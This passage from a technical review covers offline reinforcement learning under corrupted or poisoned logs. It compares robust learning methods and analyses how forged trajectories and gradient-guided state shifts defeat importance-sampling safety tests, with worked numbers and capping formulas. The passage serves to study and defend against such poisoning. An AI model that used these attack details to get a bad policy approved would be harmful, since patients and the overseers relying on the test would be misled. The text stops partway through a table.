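It is impossible to tell from the weighted returns alone whether a log's most influential records are genuine, so two proposals use additional information. One uses a set of verified trajectories to judge the rest of the log. The other uses the structure of the decision problem to estimate values one step at a time, so that no weight builds up over a whole episode.

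### Weighting trajectories by how clean they look

*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) presents a three-stage method based on behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the logged actions. The method treats the log as a mixture in which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of trajectories comes from an arbitrary bad source, and assumes that the user also has verified trajectories from the clean source.

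1. Train a classifier, the discriminator, on equal numbers of verified and logged trajectories. Its output $d$ is the estimated probability that a trajectory comes from the verified set.
2. Give each logged trajectory the weight $d/(1-d)$, raising values below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowering values above 2 to 2.
3. Train the policy on the log, multiplying each trajectory's imitation loss by its weight. The verified trajectories influence only the weights.

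The formula in stage 2 recovers a ratio of probabilities. If a trajectory has probability $p_{\text{clean}}$ under the clean source and $p$ in the mixed log, a perfect discriminator outputs $p_{\text{clean}}/(p_{\text{clean}}+p)$, and therefore

$$\frac{d}{1-d}=\frac{p_{\text{clean}}}{p}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Clean trajectories make up $1-\varepsilon$ of the log, so the log's density $p$ is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{clean}}$, and the density ratio $p_{\text{clean}}/p$ is at most $1/(1-\varepsilon)$. With 20% corruption, no trajectory should get a weight above 1.25, and a trajectory that the clean source could never produce should get a weight of 0. This ratio compares the clean source with the log, whereas an importance weight compares two policies.

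### Does the error bound depend on the contamination rate?

Pandian and Baheri bound the difference between the weighted loss on the log and the true loss on clean data. Let $N$ be the number of logged trajectories, $B$ the largest possible loss on one trajectory and $C$ the upper clip, which is 2 in their experiments. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference for every policy under consideration is at most

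$$2C\,\mathfrak{R}_N\;+\;BC\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}}\;+\;B(1+C)^2\,\eta\;+\;B\,E_{\text{clip}}$$

The first term grows with the flexibility of the policy class, which $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures by how well the class can fit random noise. The second is sampling error, about $0.14B$ for 1,500 trajectories and $\delta=0.05$. The third multiplies the discriminator's average error $\eta$ by 9 when $C=2$, so an average error of only 0.05 adds $0.45B$. The last term is the bias from clipping.

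The contamination rate $\varepsilon$ matters because it determines how large the clip $C$ has to be. Pandian and Baheri describe the bound as independent of the rate, provided that clipping causes no bias, but this requires $C\ge 1/(1-\varepsilon)$. (The lower clip adds a bias of at most $0.001B$.) A clip of 2 covers contamination of up to 50%, so it meets the condition at only the two lowest of the levels they tested, which were 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. At 80% the clip would have to be 5, which would multiply the discriminator's error by 36 instead of 9. At 100% no finite clip is large enough.

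The method can still work when the bound doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose 80% of the log is bad and the discriminator separates clean trajectories from bad ones perfectly. Clipping then gives clean trajectories a weight of 2 instead of 5, which makes the clipping term $0.6B$. But multiplying all the clean weights by the same factor doesn't change which policy fits those trajectories best, and the bad trajectories have almost no weight.

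### Results on four simulated robots

Pandian and Baheri ran their experiments on four standard tasks in which a simulated robot learns to move: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. They corrupted the logs by reversing positive rewards, adding noise to states, shuffling the recorded next states, or adding large random noise to actions. At contamination levels up to 60%, weighted cloning kept over 80% of its clean-data performance, while ordinary cloning lost roughly 0.8% for every 1% of contamination. Weighted cloning beat the best of three alternatives in 93% of settings and took 4% longer to train than ordinary cloning.

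The results at full contamination are hard to explain. With noise in the actions of every HalfCheetah trajectory, weighted cloning still scored above 10,000, against about 2,500 for ordinary cloning. Pandian and Baheri credit the discriminator with identifying the corrupted trajectories. But at this level there are no clean trajectories to give more weight, and the policy never trains on the verified set. If all trajectories are equally noisy, their weights should be similar and the two methods should learn nearly the same policy.

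The experiments also provide little evidence about forged outcomes. Cloning ignores rewards, so reversing them can affect the policy only through the discriminator's weights. All the corruption was random, and no attacker tried to fool the discriminator. *dataRLsec* (2026), which adds hash verification to the method, acknowledges that finely modelled attacks could cause it problems.

### Using verified data to evaluate a policy

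Weighted cloning learns to imitate the clean data and doesn't estimate the value of a different policy. An analyst could multiply each importance weight by the density ratio, because the average of $(p_{\text{clean}}/p)\,w\,g$ over the mixed log is exactly $J(\pi_e)$, but the ratio would have to be extremely accurate. For example, the forged patient with a dose at all twenty visits has an importance weight of 3.5 billion. In a log with 1,500 real patients, the correct density ratio for this action sequence is about one in a billion. A lower clip of 0.001 on the ratio would leave the forgery with a weight of 3.5 million, so the analyst would still need a cap.

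A simpler use of verified data is to run the safety test on it alone. The verified set in the experiments contained 20% of the expert trajectories, which is a lot for a hospital to check. If an analyst had verified 300 of 1,500 patients, the sampling margin would be about 2.2 times as wide as with all 1,500, but no forgery could affect the result. In the two-visit drug example, the margin for IS would rise from 0.28 to 0.64. To be worth the risk, a method that also uses the unverified patients has to be more precise than the test on verified patients alone.

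### Estimating values one step at a time

Value-based methods work backwards through the episode instead of multiplying ratios over all of it. They estimate how good each action is at the last step, use the result to estimate the same for the step before, and continue to the start. This requires a state that contains everything relevant to what happens next.

The twenty-visit drug example shows how much this can help. Suppose each visit adds 0.04 to the return without a dose and 0.02 with one, whatever happened earlier. The analyst then needs only the average reward with and without a dose at each visit. About 375 of 1,500 patients get a dose at any given visit, so 15 forged patients with a dose at every visit and a perfect return have little effect on each average. They raise the estimate for the new policy from 0.50 to 0.517, whereas a single forgery raises the uncapped WIS estimate almost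 to 1. An attacker who designed the 15 forgeries to distort the per-visit averages could raise the estimate to about 0.53.

The gain depends entirely on the assumption about the state. In the two-visit example where one dose cures and two doses harm, the new policy is worth 0.41 and the doctors' policy 0.66. If the state leaves out the first dose, the calculation gives the new policy 0.72, even with no forgeries. Adding the number of previous doses to the state corrects this, but over twenty visits the data become too sparse again. The new policy gives 13 or more doses to about 90% of patients, while three out of four logs of 1,500 patients contain no such patient. A few forgeries could then supply all the evidence about the new policy's typical patient. On clean data, IS is unbiased whether or not the state includes previous doses.

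### The price of robust value iteration

In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) study how well any method can learn a policy when an attacker inspects the log and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recorded steps. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features. If the states and actions form a finite table, $d$ is the number of state-action pairs.

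The algorithm is a robust version of least-squares value iteration. It splits the log into one part per time step and works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits the reward plus the estimated future value with a regression method that tolerates outliers. It subtracts a penalty from the value estimate where data are scarce, so the policy avoids actions whose value is uncertain.

On the worst problems, every method loses an amount of order $d\,\varepsilon$ relative to the best policy, when returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a hospital has 20 kinds of patient and five possible doses, for a total of 100 combinations. The rarest combination accounts for at most 1% of the recorded steps, so an attacker who can alter 1% of the log can replace everything recorded about it. The analyst then can't tell whether that dose is excellent or useless for those patients. The argument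 holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and the analyst chose how to collect the data. Estimating a single mean avoids this loss because the attacker can't concentrate on one part of the problem.

When the data cover every direction in the feature space well, the algorithm comes close to this limit without being given $\varepsilon$. Without full coverage, it needs $\varepsilon$ to set the penalty, and its loss grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

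### Why no method can adapt to an unknown amount of corruption

Zhang and colleagues prove that the need to know $\varepsilon$ is not a weakness of their algorithm. Consider a log of 1,000 patients, of whom 10 received drug A and all recovered, while 990 received drug B and half recovered. Two explanations fit these records:

- The log is clean, and drug A is much better than drug B.
- Drug A never works, and an attacker changed all 10 outcomes, which is 1% of the log.

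Given enough data, a method that finds the best policy on every clean log must choose drug A. If the second explanation is true, it loses 0.5 per patient. A larger log with the same proportions doesn't help, because the number of corrupted records grows with it. A method that guards against 1% corruption can choose drug B, but it misses a cure if the log is clean. More generally, the theorem shows that without full coverage, any method whose loss vanishes on clean data must lose at least 0.5 on some corrupted problem, with probability at least one quarter.

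A learner that could run its own trials would give drug A to more patients. When the learner has only a log, the user has to supply a limit on the corruption, as Panacea's users do when they choose $k$.

The proofs are about finding a good policy. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the factor $d$ is also unavoidable when the task is only to evaluate a given policy.

### Many features, few of which matter

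A bound of order $d\,\varepsilon$ on the loss is useless if the $d$ features are thousands of measurements that a hospital records per patient. In *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026) assume that only $s$ of the $d$ features affect rewards and transitions, and let an attacker alter whole trajectories. They aim for guarantees that depend on $s$, even when there are more features than trajectories.

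Value iteration works poorly in this setting if the data cover only one good policy. The algorithm picks its policy after computing the values and tends to pick actions with overestimated values, so its penalty must be large enough to offset overestimation at every state and action. Since the relevant features are unknown, the penalty must also allow for the worst possible set of features at each state and action, which makes it too large to be useful.

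Tran and colleagues instead use an actor-critic method, which alternates between an actor that proposes a policy and a critic that finds the lowest value for that policy consistent with the data. Because the policy is already fixed, the critic has to be pessimistic only about the policy's total value from the starting state. With $T$ steps per episode and enough data, the loss is of order $T^3\sqrt{\kappa s\varepsilon}$, where $\kappa$ measures how poorly the log covers the best policy. This rate relies on a regression method that is too slow for large problems. With a faster method, the loss is of order $T^3\sqrt{\kappa s}\,\varepsilon^{1/4}$, but the critic's problem still has no known efficient solution.

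Like a safety test, the critic produces a cautious value for a fixed policy. But the theorem bounds the critic's error only up to unknown constants, so a user can't compute a confidence bound from it. The rates are also far from practical. With 20 steps and 1% corruption, $T^3\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 800, while the total reward can't exceed 20.

### Temporal-difference learning and Q-learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of a fixed policy by updating its estimate after every step, using the reward and the estimated value of the next state. In *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, Maity and Mitra (2025) apply Huber's model to the rewards. They prove that an attacker can make ordinary TD converge to any value, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

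This attack requires unbounded rewards. With corrupted data, the method converges to $1-\varepsilon$ times the true solution plus $\varepsilon$ times a solution that the attacker controls. If the software rejects impossible rewards and the method stores a separate value for each state, the attacker's solution must lie within the range of possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1, corrupting 1% of rewards then moves the estimate by at most 0.01.

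When rewards can be arbitrarily large, Maity and Mitra's Robust-TD replaces the reward part of each update with a median-of-means over past observations, and sets that estimate to zero if it is implausibly large. Its mean squared error settles at order $\varepsilon$, which they prove no method can avoid. Robust-TD evaluates a policy from data that the same policy generates, so a hospital would have to treat patients with a new policy before it could evaluate that policy.

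Q-learning can use data from another policy, but it estimates the values of the best policy instead of a chosen one. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching*, protect Q-learning against corrupt rewards and corrupt next states. They collect data in batches, use trimmed means and clipping for each state-action pair, and update all values once per batch. The remaining error is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for corrupt rewards and $\varepsilon$ for corrupt next states, multiplied by factors that grow with the planning horizon. In a simulated grid with corrupt rewards of −1,000,000, ordinary Q-learning failed while the robust version stayed near the correct values.

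Unlike the loss in Zhang and colleagues' theorem, this remaining error does not grow with the number of state-action pairs, because under Huber's model the records an attacker can alter are picked at random. About 1% of the data on each pair is then corrupt, whereas an attacker who can choose the records can concentrate all the corruption on the rarest pair. Someone who forges trajectories after reading the log can make that choice, so the better guarantee doesn't apply.

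### Partitioning and voting

An older line of work certifies the learned policy directly. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the log into partitions, using a hash function that assigns each trajectory independently of the others. It trains a separate policy on each partition and chooses every action by a vote among the policies. Adding or removing one trajectory affects one partition and so changes at most one vote. With 50 policies and a vote of 35 to 15, up to nine such changes can't alter the chosen action. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes.

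COPA also gives a lower bound on the total reward by searching through every sequence of events the attacker could cause. This works only if the environment is deterministic, and the search grows so fast that Wu and colleagues had to shorten the episodes.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use differential privacy to remove the restriction to deterministic environments. They add noise during training so that a limited number of trajectories can change the distribution of learned policies only slightly. For the video game Freeway, they certify that corrupting 7.17% of trajectories lowers the expected reward by less than half, and give 0.008% as the comparable figure for COPA. The two figures can't come from the same log, because 0.008% of their 976 Freeway trajectories is less than one trajectory.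 In a closer comparison, with policies of similar quality, the number of trajectories that could be corrupted without changing an action averaged 59 for their method and 10 for COPA. The noise lowered the average score from 20.1 to 16.6.

Researchers have since applied voting to language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports that an ensemble of 20 models cut the success rate of one attack from 35.7% to 1.5%.

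Liu, Cullen and colleagues certify a reward by running the trained policies in the game 500 times, and COPA's search also needs access to the environment. A hospital cannot provide that access while it is deciding whether a policy is safe enough to use on patients.

### Learning a policy and checking one

All of these methods need something that IS does not, and most of them answer a different question.

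| Method | What it needs that IS does not | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cloning (Pandian and Baheri) | Verified trajectories and an accurate discriminator | A policy that imitates clean data |
| Robust value iteration (Zhang and colleagues) | A linear model, and $\varepsilon$ unless coverage is full | A policy |
| Sparse actor-critic (Tran and colleagues) | A linear model with few relevant features | A policy |
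| Robust-TD (Maity and Mitra) | Data from the policy under evaluation, and $\varepsilon$ | The value of a given policy |
| Robust Q-learning (Maity and Mitra) | Visits to every state-action pair, and the corruption rates | The values of the best policy |
| COPA (Wu and colleagues) | A deterministic environment to search, for the reward bound | A policy with certified actions and reward |
| Private training (Liu, Cullen and colleagues) | Trial runs, for the reward bound | A policy with certified actions and expected reward |

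None of these methods computes a usable lower bound on one policy's value from a corrupted log of another policy. They can still supply the candidate policy for a safety test, and a robust learner makes it less likely that forged training data will produce a bad candidate. The test data need separate protection through capping, trimming or verification.

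## What the experiments show about normalising and capping

Ozisik and Thomas attacked both estimators, with and without Panacea's cap, on two simulated tasks. The first is a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom-right corner, discounted so that a quicker route earns more. The second uses an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. A policy draws two settings for the calculator that works out a patient's insulin dose before a meal. Each episode has only this one decision, so its importance weight doesn't build up over time steps.

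For each task, Ozisik and Thomas picked a behaviour policy and a worse evaluation policy, and ran each 10,000 times to estimate its true value. The values were 0.797 and 0.728 in the grid-world, and 0.218 and 0.145 in the diabetes task. They then generated a log of 1,500 clean trajectories, added as many as 150 copies of the most damaging forgery, and computed the lower confidence bound. They repeated this 750 times and averaged the bounds.

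In both tasks, the average bound without a cap reached $J(\pi_b)$ after 49 forged trajectories with IS and after one with WIS. The bad policy passed in about 0% of trials before that point and about 100% after it.

Every evaluation policy in these experiments was bad, so a test that rejected every policy would have made no errors. The results therefore can't show how often a test approves a good policy.

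### Why IS failed at 49 in both tasks

The two tasks give the same number even though the average IS bound was on a scale of $10^{29}$ in the grid-world and in the hundreds in the diabetes task. This is because a very large $w_{\max}$ cancels in the earlier calculation, so with 1,500 clean trajectories and $\delta=0.05$ the bound turns positive at $k=49$ in any task.

If the largest weight is $10^{30}$, the bound is about $-10^{26}$ with 48 forgeries and about $+5\times10^{26}$ with 49. Neither bound is informative about a policy whose value must lie between 0 and 1. If the clean estimates are close to the true values, the required number of forgeries is exactly 49 in both tasks for any $w_{\max}$ above about 170.

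The calculation also shows that the experiments used a δ of 0.05, one of the two values that Ozisik and Thomas call typical. Only a δ between about 0.045 and 0.051 produces 49, and the other typical value, 0.01, would have produced 60.

The wide margin that produces this apparent resistance also keeps good policies from passing. On the clean log, a policy could pass only if the weighted returns added up to more than 47 times $w_{\max}$. Ozisik and Thomas warn against reading the results as evidence that IS is less sensitive than WIS.

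The number also depends heavily on the size of the log. With very large weights, IS fails after 14 forgeries are added to 100 clean trajectories, 151 to 15,000, or 475 to 150,000. As a share of the log, the forgeries needed fall from 12% to 0.3%, because more clean data narrow the margin the attacker has to overcome.

WIS failed after one forgery because that forgery outweighed much or all of the clean log. In the grid-world, a weight on the scale of $10^{30}$ lifts WIS to almost 1. In the diabetes task, a single forgery needs a weight of only about 210 to lift the bound from 0.11 to 0.218. Ozisik and Thomas instead argue that WIS is the more accurate estimator, so a small change is enough to alter the decision. This is partly true of the diabetes task, but the change in the grid-world was not small.

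### IS with the cap

Panacea's cap for IS did what the theory predicts. In the experiments, Ozisik and Thomas gave Panacea the true number of forgeries and recomputed the cap each time they added one. Write $F_k=s_n-s_{n+k}+k/(n+k)$, so that the cap is $\alpha/F_k$. Substituting it into the lower bound gives

$$L=\frac{n}{n+k}\,\text{IS}_c+\alpha\left(1-\frac{s_n}{F_k}\right)$$

where $\text{IS}_c$ is the clean estimate with capped weights. On average $\text{IS}_c$ can't exceed $J(\pi_e)$, since capping only lowers it. Setting it equal to $J(\pi_e)$ therefore gives the earliest point at which the average bound could reach $J(\pi_b)$.

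| Tolerance α | Diabetes, earliest possible | Diabetes, reported | Grid-world, earliest possible | Grid-world, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | never | none up to 150 | never | none up to 150 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 59 | 61 | 68 |
| 1 | 53 | 53 | 54 | 55 |
| 5 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 50 |

The reported failures occur at the earliest possible point or slightly later, as expected. The largest gap between that point and a reported failure is in the grid-world at α = 0.5, where the cap is about 11 and removes some of the clean estimate.

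A conference poster by Ozisik and Thomas, *Security Analysis of Safe & Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, swaps the two results for α = 0.5, giving 59 for the grid-world and 68 for the diabetes task. The calculation supports the paper's figures, because the average bound in the grid-world can't reach $J(\pi_b)$ with fewer than 61 forgeries.

With α = 0.5 or more, the cap delayed failure by at most 19 forgeries. The second term in the formula still turns positive at 49 forgeries, whatever the tolerance, and a large α then makes it grow quickly. With α = 0.1, the term never grows large enough to cause failure. The average bound peaks at about 0.20 in the diabetes task and 0.73 in the grid-world, so no number of forgeries would have been enough as long as the user knew how many there were.

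Panacea's guarantee applies to a threshold of $J(\pi_b)+\alpha$, but the experiments compared the bound with $J(\pi_b)$ alone, so the late failures don't contradict the guarantee. With α = 0.5, the threshold in the grid-world is 1.297, which no policy can reach.

One reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas took the experiments as good evidence that the new algorithm is much more robust to attack. This is fair for IS with α = 0.1, but the experiments didn't measure how much harder it becomes for a policy to pass. At 49 forgeries the cap is about 3.1 and the margin about 0.10, so a policy in the grid-world would need a capped estimate of about 0.99 out of a possible 1 to pass the raised threshold of 0.897.

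### WIS with the cap

Capped WIS at first appears to do even better. In the diabetes task, the bad policy passed after 65 forgeries with both α = 0.01 and α = 0.5, but after only one with α = 1, the same as without the cap. In the grid-world, it never passed.

It is suspicious that a fiftyfold change in the tolerance made no difference. As the section on capping derived, Panacea's formula for WIS gives a cap below the smallest weight for any α up to one half. All the weights become equal, and the estimate turns into the plain average of the logged returns. If that happened here, the value of the evaluation policy shouldn't matter, and the test should fail once

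$$\frac{k\,\big(1-J(\pi_b)\big)}{n+k}\;\ge\;s_{n+k}$$

For the diabetes task, the formula predicts failure at 62 forgeries for every small α, close to the reported 65. The difference would disappear if the average logged return were about 0.2165 instead of 0.218, and an estimate from 10,000 runs can easily be off by that much. For the grid-world, the formula predicts failure at 253 forgeries, well above the 150 that Ozisik and Thomas tried.

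The diabetes test reportedly failed at 65 forgeries. It would have taken 205 if the cap had reduced the forgeries to the weight of an ordinary patient while the clean estimate stayed at the evaluation policy's 0.145. The reported 65 fits only if the clean part of the estimate had moved up to the behaviour policy's value, or if the forgeries still had more weight than ordinary patients. If they did have more weight, changing α from 0.01 to 0.5 should have changed the result.

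So capped WIS rejected the bad policy for a reason unrelated to the policy. An excellent dosing policy would have produced nearly the same curve, and the test would have rejected it too until about the 65th forgery. The grid-world looks safer only because its logged returns already average 0.797, so a forged return of 1 adds little to the average.

In the diabetes experiment, the cap also failed to keep the bound's rise within the tolerance of 0.01. By the 65th forgery, the bound had risen by about 0.03. Raising the threshold to 0.228, as the guarantee requires, would not have been enough either, because the plain average passes that threshold after about 83 forgeries.

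At α = 1 with one forgery, the formula instead gives a cap of about 95,000 times the smallest weight. In the diabetes task, this left the forgery with enough weight to decide the result. The grid-world weights span many more orders of magnitude, so even this cap may lie below nearly all of them except the smallest. That would explain why the grid-world test didn't fail at α = 1.

### Small changes to recorded states

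Lobo and colleagues tested a very different attack and found that WIS was among the most resistant estimators. Their attacker slightly alters a limited share of the recorded steps instead of adding trajectories. In these experiments they changed only the recorded states, and they used logistic regression to estimate the behaviour policy from the altered log.

The attack has three steps.

1. For each recorded step, calculate how fast the estimate changes as the state changes. This includes the indirect effect through the estimated behaviour policy.
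2. Select the steps with the largest effect, up to the allowed share.
3. Shift each selected state in the most damaging direction, up to a size limit, and scale the shifts back if a smaller change does more damage.

The method relies on a linear approximation, so an ideal attacker could do at least as much damage. In the main comparison the size limit was half of σ, a measure of the typical distance between two recorded states. A change of that size is small compared with adding an invented patient, but larger than a rounding error.

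Lobo and colleagues tested the attack on five estimators, including WIS. Two others were per-decision versions of importance sampling, which weight each reward by the actions up to that point rather than by all the actions in the episode. One leaves the weights unnormalised, and the other normalises them at each time step. The other two were Bellman residual minimisation, a value-based method that uses no trajectory weights, and a weighted doubly robust estimator, which combines a value-based estimate with normalised weights.

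The table gives the error that the attack caused, as a percentage of the estimate before the attack. Each range is a 95% confidence interval for the average of the middle half of the runs.

| Task | WIS | Per-decision, normalised | Per-decision, unnormalised | Weighted doubly robust | Bellman residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.7 | 0.5–0.6 | 9–11 | 3.4–3.7 | 0.9–1.0 |
| HIV | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 1.4–2.4 | 140–893 | 343–441 |
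| Continuous grid | 0 | 0 | 97–98 | 26–27 | 95–98 |
| Cartpole | 0.02–0.05 | 0 | 4–41 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 47–99 | 98–100 | 0.02–0.03 | 0.05–0.07 |

The unnormalised estimator failed badly in three of the five tasks. The normalised estimators had errors below 1% in every task except Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The value-based method, which doesn't use trajectory weights, did very well in Cartpole and Mountain Car but very badly in the HIV task and the continuous grid, so avoiding those weights did not reliably protect the estimates.

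There is some doubt about how much of the log the attacker altered. The published table gives the share as 1.0, which would mean every step if it is a fraction. Neither the 2022 conference version by Lobo and colleagues nor the 2024 version explains the figure. A few percent is much more likely. The introduction reports errors above 340% for HIV and 100% for Mountain Car when only 3% to 5% of states were corrupted, and these match the table. A separate HIV test with a share of 5% also gave errors close to the table's, at 334% for the value-based method and 0.006% for WIS. Elsewhere, the text writes 0.05% where the experiments used a fraction of 0.05, so a similar mix-up in the table is plausible.

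When Lobo and colleagues altered randomly selected states in random directions, the estimates barely moved. A worst-case attack therefore clearly overstates the harm from small errors in recorded states. But this random noise is much milder than an error such as filing a record under the wrong patient's name.

Standard outlier detectors didn't reliably find the altered states. In the attack on the doubly robust estimator, one detector flagged every altered step in the cancer task but also 26% of the clean ones. In the continuous grid, it flagged every altered step and 90% of the clean ones. A second detector raised fewer false alarms but found at most 8% of the altered steps in any of the three tasks.

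### Why WIS failed in Mountain Car

Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalising protects WIS by reducing the importance of any single data point. This works only if many data points share the weight, which was probably not the case in Mountain Car.

The evaluation policy in each task was deterministic. The behaviour policy copied it but took a random action on 5% of steps (10% in the HIV task). A trajectory therefore has almost no weight if it contains even one action that the evaluation policy wouldn't take. Mountain Car has three actions, so a random action differs from the preferred one two times out of three. If an episode runs for its full 150 steps, the chance that every action matches is about 0.6%. In a log of 250 such trajectories, about one or two would have more than negligible weight.

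The same calculation gives about 20 matching trajectories out of 1,000 in the HIV task, 140 out of 500 in the continuous grid and 230 out of 500 in the cancer task. WIS was robust in all three.

An attacker in Mountain Car could therefore concentrate on one or two trajectories. Shifting a few of their states can change which action the evaluation policy prefers there, and those trajectories then lose their weight too. An error of exactly 100% suggests that every trajectory in the log lost its weight. In the standard version of the task, every step has a reward of −1, so all returns are negative and no weighted average of them can be 0. But if every weight rounds to 0, software may return an estimate of 0, which is a 100% error.

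An analyst can check for this weakness before any attack by counting how many trajectories carry most of the importance weight. One trajectory outweighing the rest is a warning sign, as it is with forged trajectories.

### What each attacker could change

WIS looks fragile in one study and robust in the other because the attackers had different powers.

| | Ozisik and Thomas | Lobo and colleagues |
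|---|---|---|
| Number of trajectories | Attacker adds up to 150 to 1,500 | Unchanged |
| Actions and returns | Attacker chooses both | Unchanged |
| Recorded states | Attacker chooses them for the forgeries | Attacker shifts a limited share |
| Behaviour policy | Known | Estimated from the altered log |
| Measure of damage | Whether a bad policy passes | Percentage error in the estimate |

If the returns are genuine, an attacker can change only how much each one counts, and normalising limits the damage, as it did with wrong behaviour policies. Without normalisation, overstating the ratio of action probabilities by about 20% at each of 100 steps in Cartpole produces an error of several billion percent. WIS divides by the same inflated weights, and its error was at most 0.05%.

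As the section on normalising showed, an attacker who can invent returns needs only one forged trajectory with a huge weight and a return of 1, and doesn't have to distort the other weights.

The direction of the attack also matters, because an underestimate could make a hospital reject a good treatment but couldn't get a bad one approved. Lobo and colleagues raised the estimate in the cancer and Mountain Car tasks and lowered it in the HIV task and the continuous grid. An unnormalised estimate of positive returns falls towards 0 if the attacker shrinks the weights, which fits the error of 97% to 98% in the continuous grid.

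In the second study, Lobo and colleagues also used a weak form of capping. They raised every estimated behaviour probability below 0.01 to 0.01, a common precaution that limits the ratio at each step to 100. Over the 30 steps of the cancer task, the product of these ratios can still reach $10^{60}$. They point out that an attacker can exploit this by pushing many probabilities down to 0.01 at once. Panacea prevents this by capping the whole product, although nobody in either study tested it against altered states.

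### Corrupted outcomes in treatment-effect estimates

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when estimating a treatment's effect from records. Some methods divide by the estimated probability of the treatment each patient received. This inverse-propensity weight plays the same role as an importance weight for a single decision. In *SHIFT*, Uehara (2026) compared nine methods on simulated data with 1,500 patients, after adding errors of about 10 in either direction to a random share of the outcomes. The table shows the typical error in the estimated effect for four of them.

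| Method | Clean data | 10% corrupted | 20% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust learner, CausalML library | 3.3 | 45.7 | 38.9 |
| Doubly robust learner, EconML library | 0.33 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| X-Learner | 0.20 | 1.05 | 1.43 |
| X-Learner with Huber loss | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Uehara attributes the jump from 3.3 to 45.7 to inverse-propensity weights that amplify the corrupted outcomes. Such weights do have this effect, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The CausalML version was already ten times less accurate than the EconML version on clean data. At 10% corruption, the errors of the EconML learner and the X-Learner both grew about fivefold, even though the X-Learner doesn't divide by propensities.

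The true weights in this simulation were also modest, below 7 for nearly all patients according to the formula for the treatment probabilities. If the weights caused the jump, the software must have estimated some probabilities as far too close to zero. Estimating the behaviour policy creates the same danger in offline reinforcement learning, and capping the weights would limit it.

The most stable method used the Huber loss, which limits each outlier's influence on the fit. It acts as a cap on outcomes instead of weights. Returns in the safety test are already between 0 and 1, so the extreme values there must come from the weights.

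## Choosing the cap and the tolerance

Panacea's cap for ordinary importance sampling (IS) depends on the corruption count $k$ and the tolerance $\alpha$. The user has to bound $k$ with evidence from outside the test data and then choose $\alpha$. The largest permitted cap is $\alpha/F_k$, where $F_k=s_n-s_{n+k}+k/(n+k)$. For any cap $c$ up to that limit, the new policy passes only if the capped estimate minus the margin $c\,s_{n+k}$ is at least $J(\pi_b)+\alpha$.

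The higher threshold is necessary because the cap still lets forgeries raise the bound by up to α. The failures at large α in Ozisik and Thomas's experiments came from using $J(\pi_b)$ alone as the threshold, so they don't contradict the guarantee. With α = 0.5, the diabetes threshold would have been 0.718, and the average bound could not have exceeded 0.46 even with 150 forgeries.

### The largest permitted cap

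Since the cap is close to the tolerance divided by the corrupted fraction, a simple rule is

$$c\approx\frac{\alpha\,n}{k}$$

The table gives the exact caps for $n=1{,}500$ and $\delta=0.05$.

| Tolerance α | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=15$ | $k=30$ | $k=75$ | $k=150$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 296 | 59 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 30 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 74 | 15 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
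| 0.01 | 15 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Halving α halves the cap. When α is close to the corrupted fraction, the cap is close to 1 and the test stops being useful. If no weight exceeds 1, the expected estimate can't exceed the plain average of the logged returns, which is $J(\pi_b)$. Even an excellent policy could then reach $J(\pi_b)+\alpha$ only by luck. So α has to be larger than the corrupted fraction, and with 75 forgeries a tolerance of 0.05 is too small.

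### How high the estimate has to be

The caps in the table are upper limits, and many of them are far too high to use. With one forgery and α = 0.1, the formula permits a cap of 148. At that cap, the test would subtract a margin of about 4.7 from the estimate, even though no policy has a value above 1.

The margin and the raised threshold together determine what a policy needs. If α is exactly the worst-case rise for the cap, the policy passes when

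$$\text{IS}_c\;\ge\;J(\pi_b)+c\left(s_n+\frac{k}{n+k}\right)$$

where $\text{IS}_c$ is the estimate with capped weights. With 1,500 clean trajectories and 15 forgeries, the bracket is 0.0415. A cap of 9.9 therefore requires an estimate 0.41 above $J(\pi_b)$. If the doctors' policy is worth 0.7, the new policy would need an estimate of 1.11.

Suppose the best policy the user can hope for is better than the doctors' by $G$. Capping never raises the expected IS estimate, so the cap must be below $G$ divided by the bracket. For $G=0.3$, this limit is 9.3 with one forgery, 7.2 with 15 and 3.8 with 75. Useful caps lie between 1 and this limit. If $G$ is smaller than the bracket, no cap is useful, and the user needs more data or a cleaner log.

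Within that range, a smaller cap lowers the required estimate but also discards genuine evidence. As the cap rises, the expected estimate grows at a rate equal to the share of trajectories with weights above the cap, multiplied by their average return, while the required estimate grows at a rate of 0.0415. The best cap is where the first rate falls below the second. Since no return exceeds 1, the cap is too high if fewer than 4.2% of genuine trajectories have weights above it.

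### A worked example

Suppose patients make three visits and can receive a helpful drug at each one. The doctors give it with probability 0.25, and a cautious new policy gives it with probability 0.5. Each dose doubles the importance weight, and each visit without one multiplies it by 2/3.

| Doses | Share of log | Weight | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
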